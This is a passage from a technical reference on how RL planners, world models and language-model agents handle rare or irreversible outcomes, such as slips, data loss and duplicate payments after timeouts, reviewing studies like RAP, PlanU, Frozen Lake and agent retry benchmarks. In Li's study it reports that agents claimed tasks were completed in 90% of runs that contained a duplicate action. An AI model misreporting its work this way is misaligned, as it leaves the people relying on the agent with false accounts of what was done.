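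Their smallest experiment has three actions. One always pays 1. The other two pay random amounts, and one of these sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. The training data came from 100,000 steps of random choices, so each action appeared equally often. Among the attempts that earned exactly 1, a third had used the losing gamble and two-thirds the safe action. An agent that copies them should earn

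$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 = -0.17$$

on average when asked for a return of 1, however much data it has. In the experiment, the return-conditioned agent earned −0.02 at the best target that Paster and colleagues could find for it. Conservative Q-Learning, a method that estimates the average return of each action, earned the full 1.0.

They also tried a simplified 2048 in which the player earns 1 for making a tile worth 128 and nothing otherwise. The return-conditioned agent averaged 0.57 and Conservative Q-Learning averaged 0.70. Training the return-conditioned agent on all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them made no difference.

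Paster and colleagues propose a fix called ESPER, which scored 1.0 on the gambling task and 0.81 on 2048. ESPER groups recorded attempts so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help predict the random part of what happened next. It then replaces each attempt's return with its group's average return, so a lucky win and an unlucky loss from the same behavior get the same label. Asking the agent for a return of 1 then means asking for behavior that earns 1 on average. The method works only where a network can learn to predict the environment reasonably well, and an accident missing from the data would also be missing from the averages.

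A return-conditioned agent isn't quite as reckless as an all-outcomes planner, because it does use probabilities. If it imitates the data perfectly, the chance that it takes action *a* when asked for return *R* is

$$P(a \mid R) \propto P(R \mid a)\,P(a)$$

where *P(a)* is how often the action appears in the data. An action that rarely leads to *R* gets little weight if another action leads there reliably. But if only the gamble ever pays 10 and the request is for 10, the agent gambles every time. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces Decision Transformer's optimism to exactly this kind of request, since its target is normally the highest return in the data. On the ledge, asking for 10 means copying only people who didn't fall.

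| How the planner evaluates the ledge | Value of the ledge route | Choice (the detour is worth 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome | 10 | Ledge |
| Average next state | 10 | Ledge |
| Best of many simulated runs | 10 | Ledge |
| Copying the attempts with the highest return | 10 | Ledge |
| A value learned from data with enough falls | About −0.1 | Detour |
| All outcomes with their true probabilities | −0.1 | Detour |

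### Predicting several outcomes and still missing one

The last row of the table requires a model that predicts a distribution, meaning several possible next states and how likely each one is. PlaNet's model does this. It splits each latent state into a deterministic part, which helps it retain information, and a random part, which lets it represent several futures. Hafner and colleagues found that planning worked well only when the model had both parts. Hafner's later Dreamer agents keep this kind of model but train a policy on simulated runs instead of searching before each action. Such a model can represent a fall from the ledge, but the agent can still miss it for several reasons.

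**The fall may not be in the data.** An agent needs 598 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome of probability 0.005 even once:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.995} \approx 597.6$$

A network trained on data without falls is unlikely to predict one. Lutter and colleagues add that a learned-model agent collects most of its data close to the behavior it currently rates best, so it learns little about other behavior. An outcome that wrecks the robot may also end data collection.

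Training an ensemble of several networks and comparing their predictions doesn't solve this. The networks disagree about situations they have rarely encountered, and some agents use the disagreement as a warning. But Lutter and colleagues note that all the networks in an ensemble learn from the same data. If that data contains a thousand steps on a ledge and no fall, the networks will agree that the ledge is safe. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey from October 2026, distinguishes randomness in the environment from uncertainty about the model. An ensemble mainly measures uncertainty about the model, while the fall comes from randomness in the environment.

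**The planner may draw too few samples.** The same arithmetic applies to simulated runs. An outcome of probability 0.005 appears at least once 0.5% of the time with one run per plan, as in PlaNet, 22% of the time with 50 runs, and 95% of the time with 598. Simulating 1,000 candidate plans 598 times each takes about 600,000 runs per decision. Even then, the outcome appears only about three times per plan, so the planner's estimate of its probability is typically off by more than half.

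Stochastic MuZero has the same limit, because it also samples chance outcomes during its search. Dreamer instead trains its policy on many simulated runs before acting, so it can encounter a rare outcome many times without slowing its decisions, if its model has learned to predict that outcome.

**The objective may give the outcome too little weight.** PlaNet adds up predicted rewards over a short sequence of actions (12, according to Rybkin and colleagues) and doesn't estimate rewards after that. If water gets into a robot's motor and the motor fails 20 actions later, the planner doesn't count the loss. A longer horizon or a learned estimate of later rewards would include it.

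The reward can also be the problem. Even an agent with a perfect model will skip the backup if the reward sets the penalty for losing the customer table at 100 steps, below the break-even point of about 197. *Towards Safe World Models* describes a safety cost separate from the reward, and distinguishes a model that is good enough for the task from one that is good enough for safety. MuZero's model could be good enough for the task but not for safety. It learns to predict only what matters for planning, so if no reward depends on the column of customer consents, training does not push the model to track that column.

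### Why tests on control tasks don't settle the question

If rare outcomes matter, models that predict a distribution over next states should do better than models that predict one next state. Experiments on robot control give mixed results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), Chua and colleagues found that planning with ensembles of stochastic networks worked better than planning with ensembles of deterministic ones. Lutter and colleagues reproduced that result only in part.

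The researchers trained stochastic ensembles and deterministic networks on recorded data from five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, catching a ball in a cup, and moving a two-legged walker and a humanoid. A planner then used each model to choose actions. The stochastic ensembles did better than deterministic networks trained to predict only one step ahead, but deterministic networks trained on several steps at once did as well as the ensembles or better. Both kinds handled the first four tasks almost as well as a planner that used the real simulator, and both failed on the humanoid.

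The humanoid failure came from errors in the learned model, not bad luck. The planner's search exploited these errors and found action sequences that made the humanoid float in midair. In the cup task, the model let the ball pass through the top of the cup. This is related to choosing the luckiest run, except that the planner exploits a model error instead of a favorable draw. Averaging over an ensemble helps because different networks tend to make different mistakes.

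The comparison provides very little evidence about rare outcomes, though. Lutter and colleagues observe that most experiments of this kind use deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, so a stochastic model has no random accidents to predict. When a stochastic model does help, they attribute the benefit to other effects, such as making it harder for the planner to exploit model errors.

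Most failures in these tasks also seem recoverable. The agent can swing a fallen pole back up or try again to catch a ball that missed the cup. Hafner and colleagues write that the walker task requires predicting how the robot interacts with the ground when it is lying down, which suggests that a fall loses time and reward but doesn't end the attempt. A deterministic planner that replans at every step should do well here, for the same reasons that FF-Replan did well in Blocksworld.

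The result still influenced how people built agents. *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control* (2021) used deterministic models partly because its own tests and those of Lutter and colleagues had found no consistent difference. That choice was reasonable for its simulated robots, but the finding would be a poor reason to use a deterministic model for a robot near a ledge.

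Paster and colleagues also write that most benchmarks for learning from recorded data are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the weakness of return-conditioned agents. In 2023, *λ-models* noted that no widely used large benchmark had random outcomes.

### Planners from 2026

Whether a learned model should predict one future or several is still an open question. *World Models* (2026), a June survey, describes deterministic models as often simpler but liable to blur different futures together, and stochastic models as better at keeping them apart. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an August textbook, still describes standard MuZero as strongest in deterministic or effectively deterministic settings, and recommends the stochastic version for systems with unavoidable randomness, such as wireless networks.

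*EpicWorldModel* (October 2026) predicts a distribution over future latent states, given what the agent has seen and done so far. The planner considers several of these states so that the agent can plan when an important part of the scene is hidden or out of view. The agent can often resolve this kind of uncertainty by looking, which it can't do with an accident. A robot that isn't sure whether there is a step behind a door can open the door and check, but it can't check in advance whether its next move along the ledge will be the one in a hundred that slips. A model that represents several futures could in principle cover both cases, but success at finding hidden objects wouldn't show that it predicts rare slips.

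Better predictions may also do little to improve reported scores. In one test, *IMWM* (June 2026), which presents a planning method, replaced the learned model's predictions with the real environment and kept everything else the same. The planner barely improved, and it did worse on one task. It failed mainly because its search didn't find good action sequences. On tasks like these, researchers have little incentive to improve how a model handles unlikely outcomes.

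The planner in that test also scored each plan by the squared distance between latent states at the end of the plan. This score has no separate term for damage along the way, so a plan that breaks a vase can score about as well as one that doesn't if the vase barely affects the final latent state.

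## Do language-model agents plan on the typical result of an action?

Some language-model agents work much like agents that plan with a learned model. Before choosing an action, they prompt a language model to describe the states that candidate actions would lead to, and they search through these descriptions. Others have no separate prediction step. They read the situation, write the next command, read the result and repeat.

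If an agent searches, you can check whether it plans only on the typical result by counting how many results its search tree holds for each action. One result per action is full determinization. An agent that acts step by step has no search tree, so the evidence has to come from its choices. If its choice stays the same however likely or severe the possible damage is, it behaves as if every action had its typical result.

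### RAP and its single next state

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAP (Reasoning via Planning), an early search-based agent. RAP uses one language model with two prompts, one to propose actions and the other to predict the next state. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey from August 2026, still describes RAP as using one model for both tasks.

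A method called Monte Carlo tree search connects the two roles. Each round works like this:

1. Starting from the current state, RAP follows the branch of the tree that looks most promising, with a bonus for branches it has rarely visited.
2. At the end of the branch, the model proposes several actions and predicts a next state for each.
3. RAP picks the action with the highest immediate reward and repeats the previous step from there, until it reaches the goal or a limit on depth.
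4. It uses the rewards along the path to update its estimate of every action on it.

RAP returns a plan after a fixed number of rounds. Hao and colleagues found that taking the path from the round with the highest reward often worked best. The search does not use the real environment.

On Blocksworld problems that need four steps, RAP solved 88% using LLaMA-33B and 20 rounds of search. The same model solved 2% with chain of thought, in which it wrote out a plan step by step.

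Hao and colleagues' pseudocode for RAP draws a single next state for each action and stores it for the rest of the search. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a rival method, instead describes RAP as querying the model several times and keeping the most frequent answer. That would be most-likely-outcome determinization, the rule FF-Replan used in 2004. RAP does draw several answers for math problems, but it uses the share of the most frequent answer as a measure of confidence, which goes into the action's reward.

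Whether RAP keeps the language model's most frequent answer or stores a single sample, its tree holds one next state per action. Like MuZero, it therefore can't plan to restore a copy of the customer table only if a conversion destroys the data. Suppose a conversion destroys the data with probability 0.005, and the language model predicts the loss at that rate. A search that keeps the most frequent answer will practically never include the loss. A search that stores one sample will miss it 199 times out of 200 and treat it as certain the other time.

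The chance is lower still because of a setting called temperature, which controls how adventurous a model's word choices are. If *p* is the probability of an outcome and *T* is the temperature, and the outcome depends on a single word, the model produces it with probability

$$p' = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

Hao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, which lowers a probability of 0.005 to 0.0013, or about 1 in 750. At a temperature of 0, the model always writes the most likely next word, so the rare outcome never appears.

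Choosing the most likely text can also hide a failure that isn't rare, because a command often has one success message and many possible error messages. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance to the message "Done" and 20% each to three error messages that begin with different words. The total chance of failure is 60%, yet at a temperature of 0 the model predicts "Done". Taking the most frequent of many samples would usually give the same answer, unless the planner first groups the error messages together.

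RAP can also pick a lucky run, like the sampling planners that keep their best simulation. If the tree contains 20 different gambles that each pay off one time in 20, there is a 64% chance that RAP has stored at least one of them as a win. The path with the highest reward may then run through that gamble.

Predicting a single next state did no harm in the original RAP experiments. Hao and colleagues tested RAP on Blocksworld, school math and logic puzzles, where each action or reasoning step has one correct result, so the only risk is that the language model predicts that result wrongly.

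### What happened when actions could fail

Deng and colleagues tested RAP and other methods on problems with random outcomes. The simplest is a choice between two stocks. One always earns a profit of 0.9, and the other earns 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.6. RAP chose the second stock. Deng and colleagues explain that RAP considered only the most frequent result, a profit of 1.

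If RAP stored a single sample instead, as in its pseudocode, it would store the win 60% of the time and then gamble. The rest of the time it would store the loss and buy the safe stock. Its average profit would be

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.72$$

which is better than always gambling but still worse than 0.9.

The test shows that considering only one next state per action can lead to a bad choice, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about the fault. First, losing is common here, at 40%, and forfeits only the profit. Second, the other methods also did badly, and determinization doesn't obviously explain why. They included chain of thought with an instruction to consider uncertainty, and DeLLMa, which asks a language model to estimate the probabilities of unknown factors and then applies decision theory. Since DeLLMa uses probabilities, its poor result must have another cause.

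Offering the gamble at winning chances of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.3 would have been more informative, because it would separate three kinds of planner. The gamble is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 0.9, so a planner that weighs each result by its probability takes it only then. A planner that keeps only the most likely result takes it whenever the chance is above 0.5, and one that assumes it can choose the result, as all-outcomes determinization does, takes it at any chance above zero.

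PlanU, Deng and colleagues' method, stores the distribution of total rewards for each action as a list of quantiles, which are values that the reward stays below a given share of the time. By default, it scores an action by the average of this list plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. On the stock problem, it learned that the gamble was worth 0.6 and bought the safe stock.

The paper also includes a version of Blocksworld in which every action fails 20% of the time. These are the success rates with the language model Mistral-7B:

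| Steps needed | Chain of thought | RAP | PlanU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 89% | 100% |
| 4 | 28% | 51% | 80% |
| 6 | 13% | 17% | 56% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 22% |

PlanU's large lead isn't evidence about irreversible outcomes, because a failed action left the blocks where they were and the agent could always try again. These problems meet all three conditions for harmless replanning. An agent that knows the right plan only has to repeat each action until it works, which takes 1.25 attempts on average, so FF-Replan should do well on them.

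RAP's lower scores must therefore have come from something other than failing to account for a disaster. The language model may have predicted ordinary results wrongly, or the agent may have run out of steps. The agent may also have continued its plan after a failed action, but that can't fully explain the scores. An agent that never checked its results would complete a two-step plan 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and RAP reached 89%, so the version that Deng and colleagues ran presumably recovered from at least some failures.

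The two methods also had different information. PlanU's search takes actions in the environment and observes the results, whereas RAP, as published, predicts them. Learning from real outcomes works well in a game that can be restarted, but it is a poor way to discover that a command destroys a customer table one time in 200, unless the agent can practice on a copy.

Two of the other tests resemble Blocksworld. In a cooking game, chopping fails 20% of the time, and in a simulated house, opening an appliance fails 50% of the time. In both tests, these failures leave the state unchanged.

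A travel-planning experiment by Deng and colleagues comes closer to testing for lasting damage, because a delay could invalidate later parts of the trip. Delays were random, with 81% of flights on time and 2% of trains late. PlanU met 22% of the constraints on average over 45 tasks, compared with 4% for RAP and 2% for chain of thought. But some constraints are ordinary requirements unrelated to delays, and the paper doesn't give scores for the same tasks without delays, so it's unclear how much of the gap the delays explain.

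Even a planner like PlanU could miss rare outcomes. Suppose it stores 20 quantiles, each covering 5% of the probability, with the lowest at the 2.5% mark. An outcome that happens 0.5% of the time lies below all of them, so making it ten times worse would barely change their average. PlanU would correctly weigh a loss that happens 40% of the time but could still ignore the accident in the customer-table example.

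### Do language models predict success too often?

All these planners depend on the language model's predictions. If the model predicts success too often, even a planner that considers several outcomes will underestimate the risk.

Language models can be poor at predicting results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, tested three recent open models on two text-based environments, one about household chores and one about science experiments. Given the situation and an action, each model had to predict the text the environment would return. Without help, the models' predictions matched the real text exactly in 0.4% to 7.6% of cases.

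Exact matching is a harsh test because it counts a prediction as wrong if it states the right facts in different words. But the predictions also scored only 13% to 38% on word overlap with the real text, where 100% is perfect overlap.

These scores don't show whether a model errs more often by predicting success or by predicting failure. A model loses as much for predicting that a locked drawer opens as for predicting that an unlocked drawer stays shut. Zhang and colleagues mention cases in which a prediction missed a detail that determines whether an action is possible. Such errors would normally make a prediction too optimistic, but the paper doesn't score them separately. To measure optimism directly, a researcher would have to compare how often a model predicts failure with how often the action fails.

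Zhang and colleagues' system, WorldEvolver, stores what happened after each real action. To make a prediction, it shows the language model the five past cases with the most similar actions, along with rules drawn from earlier mistakes. This experience improved the predictions a lot, raising exact matches to between 30% and 62%.

That helps with ordinary results more than with rare ones. Suppose an action fails badly one time in 200, and the five stored cases are a fair sample of its past results. The chance that at least one of them shows the failure is

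$$1 - 0.995^5 \approx 2.5\%$$

The five cases shown to the language model will usually all be successes. The system also runs at temperature 0, so the model would probably predict success even if one of the five were a failure.

Better predictions didn't always help the agent either. In one experiment, a language model chose worse actions with unreliable predictions than with none, and better actions with perfect predictions. Zhang and colleagues then compared complete agents in eight settings. An agent using one rival prediction method did worse than an agent without predictions in all eight, and an agent using another did worse in seven. WorldEvolver did better than the agent without predictions in six, though by small margins in several.

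The system passes a prediction to the agent only if the language model is confident in its wording. Confidence is measured as the average probability of each word (a geometric mean), and thresholds near 0.99999 worked well. This filter can discard a useful warning. Suppose the model's prediction is 20 words long and it is certain of every word except one, where it gives a 3% chance to a word that would mean failure. The average is then

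$$0.97^{1/20} \approx 0.9985$$

which is below the threshold. The agent gets no prediction and acts as it would have done anyway. It never learns that the model gave failure a 3% chance, even though the low confidence came from exactly that doubt.

### Step-by-step agents on a slippery lake

Agents without a search tree are harder to examine, because researchers must infer their expectations from their choices. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) measured those choices exactly on a small problem called Frozen Lake.

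The lake is a grid of 16 squares, numbered from 0 at the top left to 15 at the bottom right. The agent starts on square 0 and has to reach square 15. Four squares are holes, and falling into one ends the attempt. The ice is slippery, so a command moves the agent in the intended direction only one time in three. Otherwise, the agent slides to one side or the other with equal probability. If a move would take the agent off the grid, it stays where it is.

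Gross and colleagues asked a language model to choose an action in each square it could reach. In the prompt, they listed the holes, gave the 0.33 chance of moving as intended, and told the model to maximize its chance of reaching the goal and to answer with only the name of the action. They fixed the random seed so that the model always gave the same answer in the same square. A verification program then calculated the exact chance of falling into a hole, so the result had no sampling error.

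Four of the five models fell in with probability 0.96 to 0.98. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but it reached only four squares and so never reached the goal. A policy trained by reinforcement learning fell in with probability 0.18.

A natural explanation is that the four models planned as if the ice weren't slippery. To test that, it helps to know how well an agent that plans that way would perform. Gross and colleagues don't give that figure, so the one here was calculated for this reference.

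Imagine an agent that always follows the shortest path to the goal, as if every move worked, and replans after each slip. Let *p* with a square's number be the chance of reaching the goal from that square. Each command has three equally likely results, so *p* is the average of the values of the three squares where the agent may end up. The goal is worth 1 and a hole is worth 0. On the lower part of the map this gives

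$$
\begin{aligned}
p_{14} &= \tfrac13(1 + p_{10} + p_{14}) \\
p_{13} &= \tfrac13(p_{14} + p_{9} + p_{13}) \\
p_{10} &= \tfrac13(p_{14} + p_{9} + 0) \\
p_{9} &= \tfrac13(p_{13} + p_{8} + p_{10}) \\
p_{8} &= \tfrac13(p_{9} + p_{4} + 0) \\
p_{4} &= \tfrac13(p_{8} + p_{4} + 0)
\end{aligned}
$$

In the first equation, for example, the agent on square 14 tries to go right. It reaches the goal, slides up to square 10, or slides down into the edge and stays on 14. The other squares have equations of the same kind. Solving them all gives the chance of reaching the goal from each square:

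| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (squares 0–3) | 0.045 (start) | 0.027 | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| Row 2 (squares 4–7) | 0.063 | hole | 0.108 | hole |
| Row 3 (squares 8–11) | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.325 | hole |
| Row 4 (squares 12–15) | hole | 0.488 | 0.663 | goal |

If the agent goes down from square 9, it reaches the goal from the start with probability 0.045, so it falls in with probability 0.955. Going right instead is an equally short path and raises the chance of falling in to 0.963.

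The best policy for reaching the goal falls into a hole with probability 0.176, which matches the trained policy's 0.18. The shortest path goes down from square 4, but there is a hole to the right of that square, and an agent moving down slides into it one time in three. Under the best policy, the agent instead goes left, into the edge of the grid. This would waste a step if moves always worked, but here the agent stays put or slides up or down, and so avoids the hole.

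On ten of the eleven squares where the agent has to choose a command, at least one command can't put it in a hole on that move. Square 6, which lies between two holes, has no safe command, and all the best policy's risk comes from there.

The shortest-path agent resembles most-likely-outcome determinization, except that the intended result is no more likely than either slip. An all-outcomes planner could do better or worse here, depending on how it breaks ties. On square 4, for example, it would rate going left and going down equally, because either command might take it to square 8.

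### Careless planning or no planning at all

At first sight the four models' scores look like those of the shortest-path agent. The trouble is that much less capable agents also get similar scores. This reference calculated the following figures in the same way:

| Agent | Chance of falling in |
|---|---|
| Best policy for reaching the goal | 0.176 |
| Always goes down | 0.951 |
| Follows the shortest path and replans | 0.955 or 0.963 |
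| Always goes right | 0.968 |
| Moves at random | 0.986 |
| Always goes left | 1 |
| Always goes up | 0 |

An agent that always goes down, without looking at the map, does slightly better than one that plans a route and replans after every slip. So a score of 0.96 could come from either a planner that ignores slips or an agent that can't plan.

Some of the study's other figures suggest that at least two models weren't planning at all. Gross and colleagues count the states each model could reach and the transitions between them, and for Mistral 7B the counts were four and ten. From square 0, the only way to stay within four squares and never fall in is to answer "up" on each square of the top row. The agent then bumps into the edge or slides along the row forever, which gives exactly ten transitions. Mistral had a perfect safety record because it kept repeating this answer, which could never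 take it to the goal.

Llama 3.2 scored 0.97 and reached 17 states with 38 transitions. An agent that always moves right would have exactly these three figures. Llama 3.2 may have done this, but another set of answers might produce the same figures, and the paper doesn't list the models' commands for each square.

The two Gemma models scored 0.96 with 39 transitions, as the shortest-path agent would. They are the best candidates for planning on the typical result, but other mixtures of "down" and "right" could give the same numbers.

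A taxi problem in the same study also suggests that some models couldn't do the task. The model had to drive to a gas station before running out of fuel. Every state the models reached had only one successor, so there were no unlikely results to overlook. Three of the five models, including one of the Gemma models, still ran out of fuel with certainty, while the trained policy never did.

All five models are small enough to run on a laptop, and each had to answer in a single word. Their scores are a poor guide to the far larger models behind many agents in 2026, which can also reason at length before acting.

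The most useful addition would be a test on the same map without slipping. An agent that plans on the intended result of each move would reach the goal in six moves every time, whereas one that always goes right would get stuck in the top right corner. If a model solved this map and then gave the same commands on the slippery one, its choices would match those of a planner that ignores slips. Its commands on square 4 would be especially informative, because going left there makes sense only if the ice is slippery. Even then, the commands alone wouldn't show whether the model had failed to account for slips or had accounted for them and taken the risk anyway.

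## When is it safe to retry after a failure?

An agent that plans on the typical result of an action still has to respond when something else happens, and the simplest response is to try again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, fails harmlessly with probability *f* and does irreversible damage with probability *d*, and that nothing else can happen. The agent retries after every harmless failure and stops once it has either succeeded or done the damage. The damage may come on the first attempt, on the second after one harmless failure, on the third after two, and so on, so its total probability is

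$$d + fd + f^2d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-f} = \frac{d}{s+d}$$

When an agent converts the customer table in place, *s* is 0.97 and *d* is 0.005, so the chance of destroying the table is 0.51%. An agent that migrates 100 tables this way, each independently, has about a 40% chance of destroying at least one.

The final formula doesn't contain *f*, so the result depends on how likely success is compared with damage. Consider a tool that also does damage on 0.5% of attempts, but succeeds on only 9.5% and fails harmlessly on the other 90%. Retrying until the tool either succeeds or does damage now ends in damage 5% of the time, because the agent runs the same small risk ten times on average. Limiting retries lowers both the risk of damage and the chance of success. With at most three attempts, the agent does damage 1.4% of the time and succeeds 26% of the time.

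A harmless failure puts the agent back where it started, so a retry is worth the risk whenever the first attempt was. This reasoning assumes the agent knows the failure was harmless and that the next attempt has the same chances as the last one. Tool-calling agents often can't rely on either assumption.

### What a timeout hides

The competition's server always reported to FF-Replan which state it had reached. A tool may return only a timeout, meaning that no reply arrived in time. If the agent was making a payment, the payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, a study of how agents recover from such errors, Li (2026) adds that the service may still be working on the request, which will take effect later. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases.

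The retry formula shows the effect of ignoring this. Suppose an agent repeats a payment until it gets a confirmation, and the network loses the confirmation of one completed payment in 50. A confirmed payment counts towards *s*. A payment with a lost confirmation counts towards *d*, because the agent will then pay again. *d*/(*s*+*d*) is 1/50 however often requests fail before they reach the bank, so 2% of customers pay at least twice. Over 100 payments, the chance of at least one double charge is 87%. The payment service works correctly here, and all the double charges come from retrying.

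Retrying an email can also send a second copy, which the recipient can't unread. The risk of retrying a deletion depends on how the command is worded. Deleting a named file twice does no extra harm if nobody has created a new file with that name in between, but "delete the oldest record" removes another record each time it runs.

### Partial completion and idempotency keys

Partial completion means that an action has had some but not all of its effects. Suppose the migration changes account balances from dollars to cents, and the connection drops halfway through the table. If the agent runs the conversion again from the start, it multiplies the first half of the balances by 100 a second time. If it checks only the first record, it will wrongly conclude that the job is finished.

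An idempotent action has the same effect whether the agent carries it out once or several times. Setting a customer's status to "active" is idempotent, but sending a welcome message isn't. A service can make a non-idempotent action safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent attaches to its request. The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of acting again.

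The key has to be the same on every attempt, including the first. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the right key after a timeout. The prompt gave the original key and explained that repeating the request with it was safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in all 40 decisions. When the prompt also listed an invalid key and called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the original in only 10 of 40, retried with the invalid key in 11, and left the problem unresolved in 19. When the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models never made the mistake. The models ran with reasoning switched off, so Luna might do better with it on.

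Keys also have limits that don't depend on the model. A service may delete them after a while, so a retry the next day could repeat the action. In the *UndoBench* (2026) tests, keys eliminated duplicates on services that supported them but gave no protection on others.

Avoiding duplicates also doesn't show whether the job is done. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, deliberately interrupted agents' actions and replayed them. A system that combined keys with a log of actions and a check against the outside service repeated none of 200 actions, while each simpler system repeated 117. Without the check, the system still repeated no actions, but all 100 actions that had taken effect just before a crash remained ambiguous.

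### Checking before retrying

Many services don't accept keys, so the agent must instead check what its first attempt did before it retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested this on two simulated office tasks. In one, the agent creates a customer record, activates it and sends one welcome message. In the other, it records an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts after the action had started (35% probability at the highest fault level), delays before a change became visible (25%), partial completions (15%) and conflicts with other changes (10%).

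The baseline agent had instructions to retry a failed call without checking and without a key. The other agent used a wrapper, a layer of software between the model and its tools. After an ambiguous failure, the wrapper checked whether the intended change had happened and repeated the call, with the same key, only if it had not. Both agents could retry each call at most once. Mansoor and colleagues ran each agent 25 times per setting, with the same sequence of faults for both.

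| Task and fault level | Success: direct retry | Success: check first | Duplicates: direct retry | Duplicates: check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

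At the high fault level, the direct-retry agent succeeded in 96% of the invoice runs but duplicated an action in 76% of them. A test that measured only success would have missed the duplicates.

A separate experiment on the customer task compared three agents. The one that retried directly succeeded in about 58% of runs, and the one that checked before retrying succeeded in about 72%. The agent that checked but never retried did at least as well as either, succeeding in about 80% of runs, and produced the fewest duplicates. Mansoor and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from checking, since every retry is another chance for something to go wrong.

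The evidence is limited to one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and two simulated tasks with hand-written checks. Mansoor and colleagues call the reduction in duplicates significant in all six settings, but their *p*-values for the customer task at low and medium fault levels (0.0502 and 0.0622) are slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The baseline was also instructed to retry blindly, so the experiment measures how much harm blind retries do but gives little evidence of how often an agent would choose to retry blindly.

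### Requests that are still in progress

Li's study does let the models choose. It covers 25,930 runs of nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on six simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. A hidden ledger recorded every action that took effect. Each task ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once.

The six most capable models almost always checked before retrying. When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, they duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models. But when the original request was still in progress, the six models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and retried, and then the original request also took effect.

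Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. If a request never ran, the agent must eventually send it again to finish the task. A slow request looks exactly the same until its change appears, so the agent sends that one again too. Waiting works only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When every delayed request took effect after 90 seconds, a rule that waited two minutes before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a rule that waited an hour did so in only 84% of runs.

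Keys worked much better. When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. When agents retried a slow request with its original key, none of the 432 retries produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new one for the retry.

Being able to check past actions could even make duplicates more common. The most capable models duplicated 13% of actions on services that offered no way to look up past actions, where they usually asked a human operator. They duplicated about 30% on services with a lookup, because they relied on it even though it couldn't show requests in progress. Automatic retries, which many programs send before the model sees the error, were even worse. Adding them cut the share of runs in which the action took effect exactly once from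 72% to 50%.

Agents rarely noticed the damage, and reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate. They also didn't seem more careful when an action was irreversible. They repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of cases, compared with 6.3% for reversible ones, though this difference could be due to chance. Li's services are simulated and the delays are a modelling choice, so the percentages won't carry over directly to real services.

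### Repeating a call that can't work

The retry formula also assumes that the next attempt has the same chance of success as the last. If the agent called a tool that doesn't exist or left out a required argument, the same call will fail every time. Then *s* is 0, and if each attempt has any chance of causing damage, retrying without a limit will eventually cause it.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how often small language models repeat a failed call. Most agents keep a transcript of their calls and the results, which the model reads before choosing the next call. Gumaan took correct calls, introduced typical errors such as a missing argument, and compared the model's probability of writing the faulty call before and after the transcript showed it failing. Among four candidate calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models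 wrote their most likely next call, they reproduced the failed call word for word on 19% of items, up from 0% before the failure. These are averages over six models, and the share of exact repeats ranged from 0% to 43% across models.

The main cause was copying. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the tool had received the call, 83% of the effect remained. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not measurably change the probability that it would. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

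Deleting failed calls from the transcript led to more repeated failures. When one of the models worked through 24 tasks on its own, 31% of its failed calls exactly repeated earlier failures. With the failures deleted, 80% did, because the model was back in the situation that had produced the faulty call and wrote it again.

FF-Replan also repeats an action that fails and leaves the state unchanged, but only because its model predicts that the action leads towards the goal from that state. If the state has changed, it recomputes the plan and may choose a different action. A language model that copies from its transcript may repeat a failed call even when the error message gives the reason it can't work.

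Gumaan's models have between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most agents, and the effect shrank as the models got larger. Larger models can make the opposite mistake and fail to retry when they should. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on temporary errors, such as a dropped connection, where the right response was to repeat the call. Five of the six repeated it in at most 37% of cases, including one that never did.

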